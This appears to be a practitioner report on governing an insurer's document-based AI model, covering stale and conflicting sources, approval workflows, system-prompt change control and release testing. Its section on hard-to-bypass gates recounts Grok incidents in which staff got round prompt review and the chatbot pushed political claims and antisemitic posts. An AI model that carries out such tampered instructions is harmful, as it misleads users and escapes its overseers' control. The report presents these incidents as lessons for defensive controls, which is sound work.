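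Shams (2026) found the same problem with simulated company policies in *LayerRAG-Bench*. One question appeared word for word under both "returns" and "legal", with a different correct answer in each. The search ranked the right document first in only one of the two cases, but filtering by department put it first in both. However, a wrong department label can be worse than none. When Shams corrupted the labels, the filter kept the right document out of the top three for every test question, while plain keyword search, which ignored the labels, still ranked it first about half the time.

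### How much harm outdated documents do

Shams wrote each of the 80 policies in a current and a superseded version. When the search favoured documents marked as current, it ranked the right one first for 90% of 240 questions. Without that preference it did so for 48%, roughly the same as choosing between two similar versions at random.

Models are also bad at ignoring an outdated document once they receive it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. In one experiment, they repeated about 50 questions that a model could answer correctly from memory, with one outdated document attached. A Llama model got 30% wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

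The insurer should probably expect results closer to the higher figures, because workplace assistants are usually told to rely on the supplied documents. The insurer's model also never learned the 2026 policy, so it has no correct answer in memory.

Putting a date on every document helped surprisingly little. Ahmed and colleagues used 50 old documents and changed only the supposed date of the question, so that the guidance was still valid in one version and had expired in the other. The models' answers changed only modestly. But when the prompt included a statement of when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

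For the insurer, this means engineers should attach a sentence such as "Applies only to policies that started before 1 January 2026" to every passage of the old wording. That should work better than adding "2024" to the title, which is not enough.

Software can also rank newer documents higher. In the same study, when the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of answers spoiled by an outdated document by 5 to 10 percentage points. Incorrect dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher. At the insurer, this ranking would also harm customers who still have the 2024 wording, because the newest document is the wrong one for them.

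### Whether the model or a reviewer can catch conflicts

If the search returns both the 30-day and the 60-day limit, a good assistant would point out the disagreement. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 309 questions whose supplied documents contradicted each other. The best model recognised the conflict 44% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 18.5% of the time. All 13 did better on questions that came with instructions for handling conflicts. The researchers did not assign these instructions at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways, but an instruction is easy to add.

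Newer models may handle conflicting documents better. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with about 500,000 documents, including near-copies with altered facts. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 60% to 90% of the questions about conflicting documents, depending on the search method. The benchmark had only 20 such questions, and a model can give the right answer without telling the reader that another document contradicts it.

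It is safer to find the conflict before the document goes in. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a check that works as follows:

1. Software compares each new passage with similar passages from other files.
2. A language model judges whether any pair conflicts.
3. If one does, the software holds back the new passage and shows both texts to a person.
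4. The person keeps the old text, the new text or both, or writes a replacement.

The researchers uploaded two contradictory versions of each document and asked 200 questions about the altered facts. The wrong text was among the retrieved passages for 85% of these questions without the check and 18% with it. The workload was reasonable, as only 7 of the 173 conflicts the software flagged were false alarms.

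The effect on the answers was much smaller. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, which could be chance with so few questions. The wrong text had seldom led the model to give the wrong fact; more often, the model had declined to answer. The experiment also used a simulated reviewer who always chose the correct version, so it shows the most such a check could achieve with that software.

Most of the conflicts the check missed were between passages identical except for one name or number, which is a problem for an insurer. The language model detected the difference but classed it as immaterial, and it could well do the same with 30 and 60 days. The check caught 67% of real contradictions between Wikipedia articles. When someone submits a new edition of a document, the reviewer should also use ordinary file-comparison software, which will highlight every changed number.

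### Approved sources or the whole intranet

*Regulatory Guidance Assistant*, a September 2026 public record from Britain's Environment Agency, describes a pilot assistant for officers who handle permits for small sewage discharges. The assistant can search only sources that a deputy director authorised before use. Software converts the documents to Markdown, a simple text format, and refreshes the collection at 8am every day. Access rights are less of a concern because all the material is already public or the Agency could release it on request.

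However, the deputy director authorised folders and repositories, not each document in them. A new file in an authorised folder could reach officers the next morning without further approval. The Agency lists version control and "change-control gates" as protection against outdated guidance. These may stop such a file, but the Agency has not yet set a formal maintenance schedule.

With a daily refresh, officers can keep getting the old text for another 23 hours after an owner corrects a mistake at 9am. The Agency is testing updates that start as soon as a source document changes. These would spread corrections faster, but they would also spread new mistakes faster and leave less time for anyone to notice them.

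The Ask Ops prototype took in all 1,101 files from the intranets of the Cabinet Office and the Central Digital and Data Office, a government digital unit. DSIT entered "N/A" under data cleaning. The developers reasoned that a model with the complete intranet would be less likely to make things up. They relied on the system prompt to handle conflicts between policies and expected staff to open and check the cited guidance. They planned to remove retired documents in periodic reviews once the tool was live.

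One reason to approve every document is that an assistant can't answer from a policy nobody has added, and an approver may not foresee what staff will ask. But each extra document also makes the right one harder to find. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured this with 143 general-knowledge questions. As the collection grew from 10 passages to 2,489, the share of questions for which the search ranked the right passage first fell from 69% to 27%. In the large collection, the right passage was in the top ten for 55% of questions. Sun and colleagues also found that search got worse as their simulated company's collection grew from 5,000 documents to about 500,000.

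Neither government record gives accuracy figures, and both describe trials, so we cannot tell from them which design produces better answers. I still expect the Agency's design to be safer for rules that affect the public. Its assistant runs on GPT-4.1, which recognised the fewest conflicts of the models Miao and colleagues tested, so it makes sense to remove conflicts beforehand. This reason may no longer apply after the supplier's next automatic upgrade.

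The Agency's rule for reviewing answers is less clear than its rule for sources. One part of the record says that a permitting officer reviews the output every time anyone uses the tool. Another says that the tool "does not require reviewer validation for high-impact outputs" because it is a search tool. Perhaps the officer who asked the question must check the answer but no second person has to. The Agency doesn't explain the difference, and an officer in a hurry could take the second statement as permission to skip the check. The insurer should write one rule that names who checks the answer and what they compare it with.

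### What a platform's approval button covers

Many document and AI platforms have an approval feature, but it may cover only part of the checklist, which an organisation can easily overlook. In Amazon Quick, a workplace AI product, the feature controls who gets access. According to AWS's current documentation, *Approval workflows*, someone must approve a request to share a knowledge base with a new person or to give an existing user more rights, but only if an administrator has switched the feature on.

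The approver can read the content and could refuse a request because the content is wrong. But approval only gives the new person access to the knowledge base. The owner could add the 2024 wording the next day without anyone's approval, because the workflow only covers sharing requests. The approvers also keep their own access until the owner removes them by hand, so the workflow can gradually widen access even though it is meant to limit it.

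Some other products have an approval step for the text itself. ServiceNow's *Knowledge workflows* describes a setting that requires a knowledge base manager to approve an article before publication. Workday's *Submit Knowledge Articles for Approval* explains that authors who edit an approved article must have it approved again. However, an author who selects only one approver can choose anyone in the organisation, so the insurer would need its own rule about who is competent to approve what.

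An administrator can test any document-approval feature in a few minutes by getting a harmless document approved, changing a number in it and asking the assistant about that number.

### Approving documents first or correcting them in use

Some support teams do not review every document before colleagues use it. They follow Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), in which staff write articles while solving customers' problems and correct them whenever they reuse them. The Consortium for Service Innovation, which publishes the method, renamed it Knowledge-Centered Success in April 2026. The Consortium's *The Next Era of KCS* explains that the change was partly meant to make the method fit better with AI.

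Under KCS, an article whose solution nobody has confirmed is "not validated", but colleagues can already see it. It becomes "validated" when a trained colleague is confident that the solution works and the article meets the writing standard. The Consortium's *Technique 2.2* requires anyone who notices a mistake to "flag it or fix it". Trained staff correct the article immediately, and others send it to an expert.

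The main argument for KCS is that most review is wasted. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 4.1* estimates that staff will rarely or never reuse up to 80% of articles. If the insurer has 5,000 documents and each takes 20 minutes to review, the whole collection would take 1,667 hours, about a year's work for one person, and about 1,330 of those hours could go on documents hardly anyone needs. Review also causes delay. *Technique 5.2* says that the value of a support article starts to fall 30 days after someone first discovers the problem, yet many organisations that don't use KCS take 60 to 90 days or more to release one. These figures come from the method's promoters and mostly concern technical support, but the insurer's board, with its five-month backlog, would have the same problem.

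The argument for approving documents before use is that some mistakes do too much damage before anyone corrects them. KCS works best when users quickly find out that an article is wrong, and the Consortium's *Technique 2.1* makes a fast feedback loop a condition of success. A customer whose router still doesn't work after she follows the reset instructions will say so, but one who is wrongly told she has no insurance cover may not.

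An assistant weakens that loop further because KCS relies on staff reading the articles they reuse, and an agent with an assistant reads a summary and may never open the article. Some organisations that use KCS automatically publish an article to customers five days after its third reuse unless a colleague intervenes. If the insurer counted each retrieval by the assistant as a reuse, an article could reach customers when only its author had read it. An unvalidated article is also riskier in an assistant's index than in search results, where a colleague can see its status and be careful. The assistant may blend it with official policy and state both with equal confidence.

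In practice the two approaches are compatible. KCS has a separate category for policy, legal and regulatory articles, which only designated people can create or change. The University of Maryland keeps KCS articles and approval-based articles in one system, with a setting for legal content. AI-written articles are harder to assign to either approach, and the Consortium's *Knowledge-Powered AI* lists their ownership and review among the questions its members are still discussing.

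The insurer could require advance approval for policy wordings, payment limits and anything else that determines what a customer receives, and use KCS for matters such as resetting a customer's online account. The assistant would search only validated KCS articles. Every answer would need a button that sends reports of mistakes to the owner of the document the answer was based on.

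## Approving prompts and changes to them

A fault in the system prompt can spoil any of the assistant's 6,000 daily answers, while a fault in the shared refund prompt matters only when an agent picks that prompt, perhaps 40 times a day. The insurer should therefore put every system prompt change through the full procedure below and review each shared prompt according to its risk level.

System prompts change a lot. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, examined 407 of them from 62 companies. Most had leaked, so they may be incomplete or altered, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of its own. From one release to the next, Anthropic added or removed 1,300 to 1,400 words on average, counting each replaced word twice. Five recent published prompts averaged about 3,000 words. At that rate, an approval given at launch would soon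 cover little of the current text.

### What the system prompt should settle

The approver checks each new version of a prompt against the list below. Models do not always follow a clear instruction, so the last column has a suggested question for testing each item.

| Item | Example line at the insurer | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Answer only questions about our home insurance." | "Does her travel policy cover skiing?" The assistant should decline |
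| Permitted sources | "Use only the supplied passages, and name the document and policy year." | "Is theft from a shed usually covered?" The answer should follow the insurer's wording, not common practice |
| No source found | "If the passages do not answer the question, say so and give the policy helpdesk's number." | A question about drone damage, which no document mentions |
| Forbidden advice | "Do not recommend a policy or advise anyone to cancel." | "Would she be better off with our premium cover?" |
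| Personal data | "Do not repeat names, card numbers or health details." | A question with an invented name and illness in it |
| Tone | "Use plain English, and do not sound more certain than the document." | "So she's definitely covered?" when cover depends on the cause of the leak |
| Exceptions | "State any condition or exception that could change the answer." | "Customer cancels on day 21. Refund?" |

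The prompt's line on personal data limits only what the assistant repeats. The agent has already sent the data by the time the model reads that line, so a filter has to block the data before it reaches the model.

Models do not reliably meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, even those a sensible person would meet without being told. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. In 41% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather, the figure was 23%. An exception to a refund rule is this kind of requirement.

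Model updates are also more likely to reduce performance on omitted requirements. When the researchers switched to a newer version of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text from the same prompt.

But models are less reliable at following a prompt that states everything. They followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85% and a smaller Llama model 80%. Newer models probably do better, but these prompts were only about 300 tokens long, and many real ones are ten times that length.

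The insurer should state in the prompt every requirement whose breach would harm a customer, and look for cuts among the rest. Format requirements are a good place to start, since models met them in 71% of cases when the prompt omitted them. As Yang and colleagues recommend, the insurer should keep testing the requirements it has cut, because the next model may not meet them by default.

### From draft to full release

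A change to the system prompt goes through eight steps:

1. The author edits a copy of the live prompt.
2. The author writes down the reason for the change and how the answers should differ.
3. Software shows the old and new versions side by side and marks every changed word.
4. Software runs automatic checks and a fixed set of test questions.
5. A subject expert checks the content, and an approver other than the author decides whether the change can go ahead.
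6. A small group of agents uses the new version.
7. Everyone gets it.
8. If something goes wrong, the person on duty restores the old version.

Software developers often fail to document changes to prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers normally attach a note when they save a change, but only 204 of the 931 notes mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those contained little more than "Update prompts". That left 62 notes, or 7%, with specific information about the prompt change. Companies may keep better records than open-source projects, but it isn't safe to assume so.

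A useful reason for a prompt change would be "Agents say the answers are too long to read during calls. They should be able to find the answer in five seconds." The approver can then judge whether the change achieves this, and whether a different layout would do it with less risk.

The comparison in the third step makes it hard for an author to slip in an unexplained edit, but it draws attention away from unchanged text. In one project that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied, a developer changed the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150 but left "the next 400 lines" in the last line of the prompt. A reviewer who read only the marked words would have missed the conflict, so somebody has to read the whole prompt as well.

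A language model can help look for contradictions, but it raises many false alarms. The same researchers used one to screen all the changes, and it flagged 205, of which two people confirmed 15. That many false alarms would be a nuisance for a company with hundreds of changes, but the insurer might make five changes a month and could check every warning in a few minutes.

Simpler software can check that required lines are still there, that links work and that the prompt does not mention a withdrawn policy. Patsakis and colleagues found 15 different model names and six web addresses in one leaked prompt of 34,900 words, and any of these could go out of date. They also found that 286 of the 407 prompts contained wording that favoured both short and thorough answers. Their software only matched keywords, so many of these instructions may apply to different situations and not conflict. Still,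 an editor who adds "be brief" to a prompt that asks for complete answers leaves it unclear which instruction should take priority.

### How "be brief" removes an exception

Suppose the insurer's editor does exactly that. Under the 2026 cancellation terms, a customer who cancels after the first 14 days gets no refund for the current month (about £40) unless she is cancelling because she has sold her home. The assistant used to give both the rule and the exception, but after the change it often gives only the rule, so agents refuse refunds to customers who have just sold their homes.

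The approver could reread the new prompt and still miss the problem, because "Be brief" is a reasonable instruction that has nothing to do with refunds. To foresee the harm, she would have to predict which words the model would cut from its answers about every rule in every document. A check that answers are grounded would also miss the problem, because the passages support every claim in the shortened answer.

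A test question can reveal the fault, but most questions about refunds would not.

| Test question | Likely answer after the change | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| "Customer cancels on day 5. Refund?" | "Yes, in full." | No, because the exception is irrelevant |
| "Customer has sold her home and cancels on day 21. Refund?" | "Yes, for the current month." | No, because the question mentions the sale |
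| "Customer cancels on day 21. Refund?" | "No refund for the current month." | Yes, because the answer should mention the exception or ask why she is cancelling |

An expert testing the exception will write the second question, but an agent who has never heard of it will type the third. The test set therefore needs questions that leave out the decisive fact, along with a note of what a correct answer must mention. The software should put each question to the old and new prompts several times, because answers vary.

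The overall score can hide the damage. If four of 200 test questions concern exceptions and the new prompt fails all four, the score falls by only two percentage points, and it may even rise if shorter answers do better elsewhere. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASPER* that an overall score is too coarse to show what has got worse and that one failed question may mean little, so they compare groups of related test cases. Their experiments involved software repair, but the insurer could apply the same idea by blocking any release that does worse on the exception questions as a group.

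*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change to the prompt templates, the model or how the search ranks documents. The tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and do not require identical text. This suits the insurer, because "be brief" is meant to change the text.

Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the company released the change on 16 April. Later, while investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each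 and ran broader tests. One test showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Nobody bypassed a gate to make the change, which passed its tests because they did not measure what the line damaged. Stricter control over who can edit the prompt would not have prevented this. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

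The 3% figure comes from a programming tool, so the insurer cannot use it to estimate how many exceptions its own assistant would drop. But "Be brief, but include exceptions" might fail too, because Anthropic's line already allowed for longer answers when necessary. The editor could instead ask for the answer in the first sentence and any exceptions in the second, then run the same tests on that version.

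### Limited release and return to the old version

If 50 of the insurer's 1,000 agents get the new prompt first, a fault can affect 300 answers a day instead of 6,000. The insurer should choose these agents at random, because volunteers are likely to be more experienced or more forgiving. Their team leaders can then compare them with the other agents and might notice, for example, that the 50 agents open the source documents more often because the answers no longer contain enough information.

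A small group will quickly reveal broken formatting or a flood of refusals, but it can easily miss a rare fault. With 40 refund questions a day across the call centre, the 50 agents would ask about two a day, or ten in a working week. If one customer in ten has sold her home, the chance that at least one of those ten questions involves a sale is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Even then, the agent would have to notice the answer was wrong.

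The insurer should release one change at a time if it can. Anthropic had made two other changes to Claude Code in the weeks before the length limit, one of which contained a bug. Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general decline in quality, and at first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It now plans to release changes that might lower quality gradually, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a set time before more people get it.

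To return to an earlier prompt, the insurer needs an exact copy of it and a record of the model version and search settings used with it. The old prompt may not suit a newer model, and it may refer to a document that has since been removed from the index. Staff should practise switching back before they need to do it.

Restoring the prompt does not help customers who have already received a wrong answer. If the "be brief" instruction was live for ten working days, agents asked the assistant about 400 refunds, and about 40 of those customers had sold their homes. The insurer may owe them up to £1,600 in total. If the software recorded the prompt version with every answer, the insurer can find these customers fairly easily. Otherwise, staff may not know which days to search.

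### Making the gate hard to bypass

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

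xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish its prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not explain who had made the change or how they had got around the review.

An earlier incident is closer to what might happen at an insurer. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the line once people pointed it out. In a post quoted by the software developer Willison in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help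 and had not asked anyone for confirmation. A call-centre manager with access to the prompt could easily make a similar unapproved change to shorten a long queue.

Both incidents show the weakness of a review that staff can choose to skip. The insurer should have the assistant's software load prompts only from a protected store of approved texts, so that nobody can edit the live prompt directly. A few administrators will still need emergency access, and the system should alert a second person whenever they use it.

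Even if the prompt file is protected, other software may be able to add instructions to what the model receives. On 7 July 2025, an xAI update to a different part of the code inserted abandoned instructions into Grok's prompt, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", and that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions.

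By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and anyone reviewing that copy would have been reading a different text from the prompt in use.

The insurer can guard against this by checking what it sends to the model. Software can calculate a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then fingerprints the fixed part of each message and blocks the message if the two codes differ. The fingerprint must exclude the question and the retrieved passages because they change every time.

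These were public products, so they are only partly comparable to an internal assistant. Grok's users could see one another's strange replies and complain publicly. The insurer's agents each see only their own answers, and a missing exception is much harder to notice than praise for Hitler. The accounts of what went wrong also come mainly from the companies responsible, and xAI's statement on the May incident leaves out most of the technical details. The cases show several ways a gate can fail, but not how often gates fail or whether the promised controls work. xAI's promises in May did not prevent the July incident, which came through a different route.

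### Looking after shared prompts

Shared prompts are less dangerous individually, but there may be hundreds of them and they can quickly become untidy. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24,800 prompts in 92 public repositories on GitHub, a website where developers share files. About 10% of the prompts were exact copies of others, and 55% contained a spelling mistake. Of the 67 repositories that existed only to collect prompts, five gave any information about authors.

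The spelling mistakes probably do little harm, but duplicate prompts are a problem. If the insurer corrects one copy of the refund prompt, some agents will continue to use the other. The public collections date from 2021 to 2023 and consist largely of marketing prompts, so a company library with a manager is probably in better order. It should have one copy of each prompt, with a named owner, a stated purpose and a review date. When the owner withdraws a prompt, agents need to hear about it, because some will have saved the text in their own notes.

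A good shared prompt can prevent mistakes that the system prompt would allow. The current version reads "What refund is due if the customer cancels today?" The insurer could change it to "What refund is due if the customer cancels on [date] because [reason]?" and prevent agents from sending it until they have filled in both blanks. An agent who has to enter a reason will ask the customer for one. If the customer has sold her home, the question will mention the sale, and the assistant will be much more likely to find and state the exception.

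The approver has to test a shared prompt together with the current system prompt, because the model receives both. A new system prompt can also break a shared prompt that nobody has edited. For example, a new instruction to "be brief" could shorten the answer to a shared prompt that asks for every document a claimant must send. The insurer should therefore include its most-used shared prompts in the tests it runs before each change to the system prompt.

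## Testing answers before release

A release test is a fixed set of questions that software puts to a new version of the assistant before staff can use it. How much the approver learns from the test depends on which questions are chosen, how the answers are marked and, more than most people expect, how many answers there are.

Many companies that build these assistants test answers without a fixed set of questions. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, mostly in Europe, about their RAG systems. At eight of the 13 companies, experts tested the answers by hand, usually relying on their own impression of what was right. Only two of those eight gave the testers a fixed set of questions. Two other companies used automated scoring. One of them, whose system gave outputs that were simply right or wrong, built its test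 from anonymised past queries. The other used a language model to score accuracy and tone.

The interviews took place in spring 2025, when 12 of the 13 systems were still in development, so practice has probably improved since. The researchers suspect that firms test by hand because a good set of questions is expensive to collect and soon goes out of date.

### Choosing the questions

The best test questions are ones staff have asked, because invented questions are rarely as terse and incomplete. Before launch, the insurer can take real questions from helpdesk tickets and intranet searches. During a pilot, it can use the assistant's own records, after removing names and policy numbers.

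If there are no records of users' questions, somebody has to write the test questions. For an early benchmark of GOV.UK Chat, content designers wrote ideal questions and answers, and subject experts assessed the chatbot's replies by hand, according to *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024). The Open Data Institute generated over 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK pages and used them to compare 11 models. Generating questions takes little effort, but a question made from a page always has an answer on that page and tends to share its vocabulary, which makes the search look better than it is.

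The insurer could start with five groups of questions.

| Group | Number | Where the questions come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 430 | A random draw from the last three months | "Excess for escape of water?" |
| Rare | 60 | A few for every product and procedure | "Lodger moved out, does cover change?" |
| High-harm | 60 | Complaints, past mistakes and claims experts | "Customer away 6 weeks, pipe burst, is she covered?" |
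| Unanswerable | 50 | Subjects that no document covers, or that are out of scope | "Is drone damage covered?" |
| Rewordings | 180 | Three other versions of each high-harm question | "Escape of water, unoccupied 42 days, claim ok?" |

Only the random group shows how often agents receive wrong answers, so the insurer should report its score separately. If the assistant gets 95% of the random questions right and 75% of the 170 rare, high-harm and unanswerable ones, the combined score is 89%, which understates its accuracy in ordinary use and overstates it on the difficult questions.

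Each question also needs a marking guide that gives the correct answer, the clause that supports it, any exception the assistant must mention and whether the assistant should decline to answer. A second expert should check the guide, because mistakes are common even in careful work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had got wrong. They had 251 groups of questions that most people in a trial could answer, but dropped 115 after finding problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

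Engineers should not see the questions used to decide a release. If they do, they will adjust the prompt until the assistant passes those questions, and the score will rise more than the quality of the answers. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. The insurer could likewise give its engineers a separate practice set.

### Scoring an answer

Four scores cover most of what can go wrong:

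- **Correctness:** the answer is right for this customer.
- **Groundedness:** the retrieved passages support every claim in the answer.
- **Completeness:** the answer includes every condition and exception that the agent needs.
- **Proper refusal:** the assistant declines when the documents contain no answer, and answers when they do.

The burst-pipe question shows how an answer can pass on one score and fail on another.

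| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Complete? | Right to answer or decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Her 2026 policy covers this until the home has been empty for 60 days." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, she is covered." | Yes | Yes | No, the limit and policy year are missing | Yes |
| "No, the limit is 30 days." The search found only the 2024 wording. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Yes, insurers usually allow 60 days." The search found no limit. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
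| "I could not find this. Please call the policy helpdesk." | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No, the 2026 wording has the answer |

Answers can score much higher on correctness than on completeness. *Follow the Entities* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the right documents for questions about a simulated company, and a model judge rated the answers 97% correct but only 81% complete. At the insurer, a report on correctness alone could fail to show that exceptions disappeared after the "be brief" instruction.

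In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a small assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.63 for groundedness and 1.24 for correctness. Answers about postponing an exam got full marks for groundedness, but those about scheduling averaged only 0.87. That score is imprecise because it covers just five questions, but it would still be a good reason to test scheduling further before release.

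A marker can score a long answer by dividing it into separate claims. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (myndrws, 2025) describes software that does this, comparing the claims with a reference answer to score correctness and with the sources to score groundedness. The developer often saw good answers fail, apparently because they differed in length from the reference. A list of required points should work better as the reference than a model paragraph, since a short answer can then pass if it contains them all.

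Tests need to measure both how often the assistant declines questions that have no answer in the documents and how often it wrongly declines questions that do, because an assistant that declined every question would never give a wrong answer. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 6,000 daily questions have no answer in the documents. If the assistant wrongly declines 5% of the other 5,800, agents have to look up 290 answers a day themselves.

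GOV.UK Chat's six evaluation criteria, which the Government Digital Service published in May 2026, include versions of all four scores and add two more.

| GOV.UK Chat's criterion | What it requires | How the insurer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers strictly follow the GOV.UK content retrieved | Compare each claim with the passages |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Count wrong refusals, and replies to unanswerable questions |
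| Factual accuracy | All facts agree with GOV.UK sources | Compare the answer with the marking guide |
| Factual completeness | Answers contain all necessary details | Tick off the required points |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Repeat and reword the question |
| Reputational safety | The risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low | Try to provoke an insult or a false promise |

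Each new version of GOV.UK Chat was meant to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. This rule is useful for approvers because improving one criterion often worsens another. For example, an assistant that declines to answer more often will usually make fewer factual errors but leave more questions unanswered.

GOV.UK Chat also gives "partial" answers when its sources cover only part of a question. The insurer's marking guide should specify when a partial answer is acceptable, or two markers will score the same answer differently.

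### How many questions a test needs

If experts find no mistakes in the assistant's answers to 300 random questions, that does not prove the assistant is almost perfect.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that one random answer is right is 1 − p. The chance that all 300 are right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. By convention, the upper limit for p is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

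(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

With 95% confidence, the true error rate is no higher than about 1%. At the insurer, that would still allow up to about 60 wrong answers a day. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of questions after a perfect score, gives almost the same result. To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, or six wrong answers a day, with the same confidence, the assistant would have to answer 3,000 random questions without a mistake.

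The sample of 300 answers is more likely to contain a few mistakes than none. If 15 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. That range means 180 to 490 wrong answers a day.

Comparing two versions takes more questions because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the old version gets 95% right and the new one 90%, so that errors double. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, known as 80% power. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of questions per version, n, follows from three steps:

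1. The variance of the measured difference is (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n, or 0.1375 / n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.
2. To keep false alarms at 5%, the insurer reacts only to a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors.
3. To cross that line 80% of the time, the true fall must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

Five percentage points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

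n = 2.8² × 0.1375 / 0.05² = 431

The insurer needs about 430 questions per version, which is why its random group has that many. With 200, it would have only a 48% chance of detecting the same fall. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 93%, would require about 2,200 questions per version.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. The insurer can usually do better by giving both versions the same questions and looking only at those where the result changed. Suppose the old version gets 190 of 200 right and the new one gets 180. Treated as separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But suppose the new version fails 12 questions that the old one got right, and correctly answers two that the old one got wrong. If the change had made no difference, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new success,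 and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. The engineers can also examine the 12 new failures to look for the cause.

### Why each question needs repeating and rewording

An assistant can answer a question correctly during the test and wrongly the next day. Kelly and colleagues measured this with 544 questions in 136 groups, each containing an original question and three close variants, with changes such as different names or reordered clauses. They put every question to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would get four attempts at all four versions right.

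The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they got all 16 attempts right for an average of 86% of the groups. Differences between models were also much larger when all 16 attempts had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

Repeating a question and rewording it reveal different faults. Averaged across the models, about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repetition exposes these inconsistent answers, but it can't show that a model would fail a slightly different question, as often happened. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions.

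The insurer should not expect the same failure rates, because the researchers chose questions that had made models fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On text-only groups, the nine best models got all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time. The models also answered without searching any documents, which removed one source of variation.

Repeated runs are most useful for the high-harm questions. If the assistant omits an exception in one run out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, and five runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). If the fault is equally likely in all four wordings, five runs of each have a 99% chance of revealing it. Testing 60 high-harm questions this way produces 1,200 answers.

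In the random group, adding questions is more useful than repeating the same ones. Asking 300 questions once gives more information about the overall error rate than asking 100 questions three times, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

### When a model marks the answers

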